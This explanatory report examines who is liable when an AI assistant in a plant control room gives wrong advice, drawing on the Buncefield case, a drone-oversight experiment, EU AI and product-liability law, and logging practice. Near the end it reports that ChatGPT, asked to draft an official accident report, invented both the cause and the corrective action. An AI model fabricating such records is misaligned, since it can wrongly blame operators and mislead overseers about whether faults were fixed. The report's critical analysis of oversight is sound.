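The figure for Total comes from Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* (2010). The regulators' report lists £2.6 million, but the higher figure is consistent with the combined fines and costs of about £9.5 million.

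The judgment against Hertfordshire Oil Storage is the strongest evidence for the objection. The company had no employees, its board met twice a year, and it had left the daily work to Total. Under Britain's major-hazard regulations, it still "could not delegate its obligations". By the same reasoning, an owner could not hand those obligations to an AI assistant or its vendor.

The suppliers' convictions matter too. TAV knew the padlock was essential and did not make this clear to its customers, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought it was there to prevent tampering. An integrator that knows when a diagnosis is unreliable and does not tell its customer is in a similar position. But a £1,000 fine is unlikely to worry a supplier, even though courts consider what a company can afford.

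Buncefield is weaker evidence about errors that are hard to foresee, because anyone who counted how often the gauge stuck could have seen the companies' failures beforehand. The main British safety duty requires only what is "reasonably practicable", so a plant owner who had tested an AI assistant carefully and then met a new kind of error might have a good defence.

Total's estimated liability for compensation was up to £750 million, far more than the fines. The claimants could rely on vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. Total and the joint venture admitted that one of them was liable for the supervisor's negligence, but disputed which one. According to The Independent's *Total liable for Buncefield fire, court rules*, the judge decided that Total had failed to show that the joint venture was liable.

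A vicarious liability claim needs a careless employee. An AI system is not an employee, so if the reactor's operator had acted reasonably on its wrong advice, the technician could not bring this kind of claim for the software's mistake. The technician's lawyer would therefore have a reason to argue that the operator had been careless, even though the employer would pay. Alternatively, the technician could try to show that the company itself was at fault. The Buncefield court also found fault of this kind. According to Maitland Chambers' *Colour Quest v Total Downstream [2009]*, one cause of the accident was the failure to set up an adequate system to prevent overfilling.

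### How responsible people feel

Courts decide who is liable, but how responsible operators feel may affect how carefully they check an AI's recommendations. Faas and colleagues used a simulated delivery drone to test whether AI support changes how responsible people feel.

The study recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after cleaning the data. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos in which a drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

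The correct action was available in each of the first nine flights, but in the tenth the drone crashed no matter what the participant chose. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and rated the responsibility of the AI system and its developer in the same way.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. Having two, four or six made no significant difference. The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and produces a statistic called H. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives a rough measure of how much of the variation the groups account for:

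| Rating | H | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| My own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| The developer's responsibility | Not significant | Not significant |

According to the paper's abstract, judgments of the AI system's responsibility did not change, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Either way, the effect was far smaller than the effect on people's own sense of responsibility. People with one option felt less responsible, but they did not shift the same amount of responsibility to the AI or its developer.

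The one-action group also chose faster and more accurately, as expected, since the only available action was the right one. Greying out two or four options did not make people measurably more accurate. In this experiment, the support improved decisions only when people could do nothing but approve or reject a single action. Fewer than 2% of all decisions were to reject every action.

In the last flight, none of the six options could have saved the drone, yet participants with several buttons still felt more responsible for the crash than those with one. This casts doubt on the researchers' interpretation that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. The appearance of a choice may be enough to make them feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against giving overseers "pseudo-choices", which a designer could add to make an operator feel responsible without giving them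 any more control.

A control-room assistant that shows one recommendation with an "accept" button resembles the one-action condition. Its operator may feel less responsible and check less carefully, while an investigator reading the log would see that the operator approved the action. The experiment cannot confirm this for plants because its participants were not trained operators, nothing real was at stake, and the researchers did not measure how outsiders assigned blame. They also did not ask about the employer, who would face legal action first after a plant accident.

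### What European law requires

The EU's main law on major hazards, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. The company that runs such a site must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities that it has done so. This duty covers AI like any other equipment.

The AI Act adds strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, but most control-room assistants in chemical plants probably fall outside that class. The Act's list of critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list, which omits chemical plants and refineries, as exhaustive. The draft also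 limits the category to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. The requirements could therefore cover a designated power company but not a chemical plant with a more dangerous process.

An AI system can also be high-risk under product law. According to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party assessment. One of those laws covers pressure equipment, so AI built into a vessel's protective device could qualify. An assistant that only gives advice on a screen is much less likely to qualify.

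The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that its vendor describes as a productivity tool could therefore still count if a wrong diagnosis can lead to a rupture.

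The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a guidance page, show how uncertain the boundary is:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies on an electricity grid to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies on an electricity grid for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns grid operators of a likely outage so that they can act | No |
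| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has separate safety systems | No |

The top two systems could be the same software. The Commission excludes the second because it merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". But it also states in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk. If operators often accept wrong advice, having someone there to check it is a poor reason to treat the system as harmless.

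If a system qualifies as high-risk, its owner must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must design it so that people can override it. A supplier whose AI model forms part of the system must agree with the provider in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get.

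Under the 2026 regulation, someone who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one normally becomes its provider, and the original provider has to disclose known limitations and failure modes. But the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could include such a clause to discourage dangerous uses, or to avoid answering questions after a customer ignores it.

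None of these duties applies yet, because the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An assistant that also evaluates plant operators falls under the Act's separate employment category, whatever kind of plant it is in.

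### When the software itself is defective

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to an injured person. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. For earlier products, the 1985 directive still applies, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

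Suppose the owner bought the reactor's assistant under the new rules. The injured technician could claim against the integrator that sold it, and possibly against the model supplier as the maker of a defective component. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The technician would still have to make the claim plausible, for example by showing that the assistant displayed one cause when the readings fitted two.

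The directive also makes it harder to shift the blame onto the operator. The integrator cannot reduce the technician's compensation on the grounds that the operator, a third party, also made a mistake. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If the rupture had injured the operator instead, the integrator could argue that the operator was careless to accept the advice without checking it.

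Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The owner would have to recover the cost of the reactor through its contract or insurance, and many software contracts limit what the vendor pays. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, so national law still governs claims based on carelessness.

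### Records, named owners and the right to override

Engineers and safety researchers propose several ways to establish who knew what before an accident. A useful log records what the AI displayed as well as what the operator did. Two versions of the reactor's log show the difference:

| Time | Log of the operator's actions only | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | No entry | Thermometers disagree. Assistant, version 3.2, displays one cause with a confidence of 91%. |
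| 14:06 | Recommendation accepted | Operator opens the pressure trend, which takes 40 seconds to load, then accepts. |
| 14:14 | Pressure trip | Pressure trip. Assistant still displays the same cause. |

The left-hand log makes the operator look careless. The right-hand log shows the missing alternative, the slow display and the model version. It would also protect the vendor if the assistant had displayed the right cause and the operator had ignored it. Such a log contains personal data, so the limits on using operators' records for other purposes should apply to it too.

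The records kept at Buncefield were poor. Supervisors logged the sticking gauge only sometimes, and the handover forms were not designed for deliveries from the pipeline that overfilled the tank. The investigation took more than four years. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for an investigation that long, so an owner should preserve all records as soon as an accident happens.

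People, not a language model, should also write the accident report from those records. In *Ethics and AI*, John McDermid, a software engineer and board member of Britain's safety regulator, describes asking ChatGPT to write the official report that British employers must file after an accident. ChatGPT invented both the cause and the corrective action. A false report like that could blame an operator or lead people to believe the fault had already been fixed.

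Each model also needs a named owner. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to assign oversight explicitly because it does not arise by itself. They would divide the work among the operator who monitors individual outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer. In a plant, one engineer could be responsible for approving updates, keeping the list of known failures, and withdrawing the model when it becomes unreliable. At Buncefield, by contrast, all control-room staff could change the alarm settings.

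Naming a responsible person or company is not enough. Hertfordshire Oil Storage was formally responsible, but a contractor wrote its safety report and the board never scrutinised it. An engineer who is named as a model's owner but cannot switch it off, or has no time to review it, would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Aviation's "just culture" should protect operators who override the AI and those who follow it. Operators should not be punished for ruining a batch by cooling it unnecessarily, or for following plausible advice that the owner had told them to use.

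The plant's contracts and manuals can undermine this protection before anything goes wrong. A vendor may state that its assistant is for information only and that the user must verify every recommendation. An owner who copies that sentence into the operating procedures should be able to name the instrument operators would use for the check and show that they have enough time to use it. In the reactor case, that instrument would have been a third thermometer, which the owner had not fitted.
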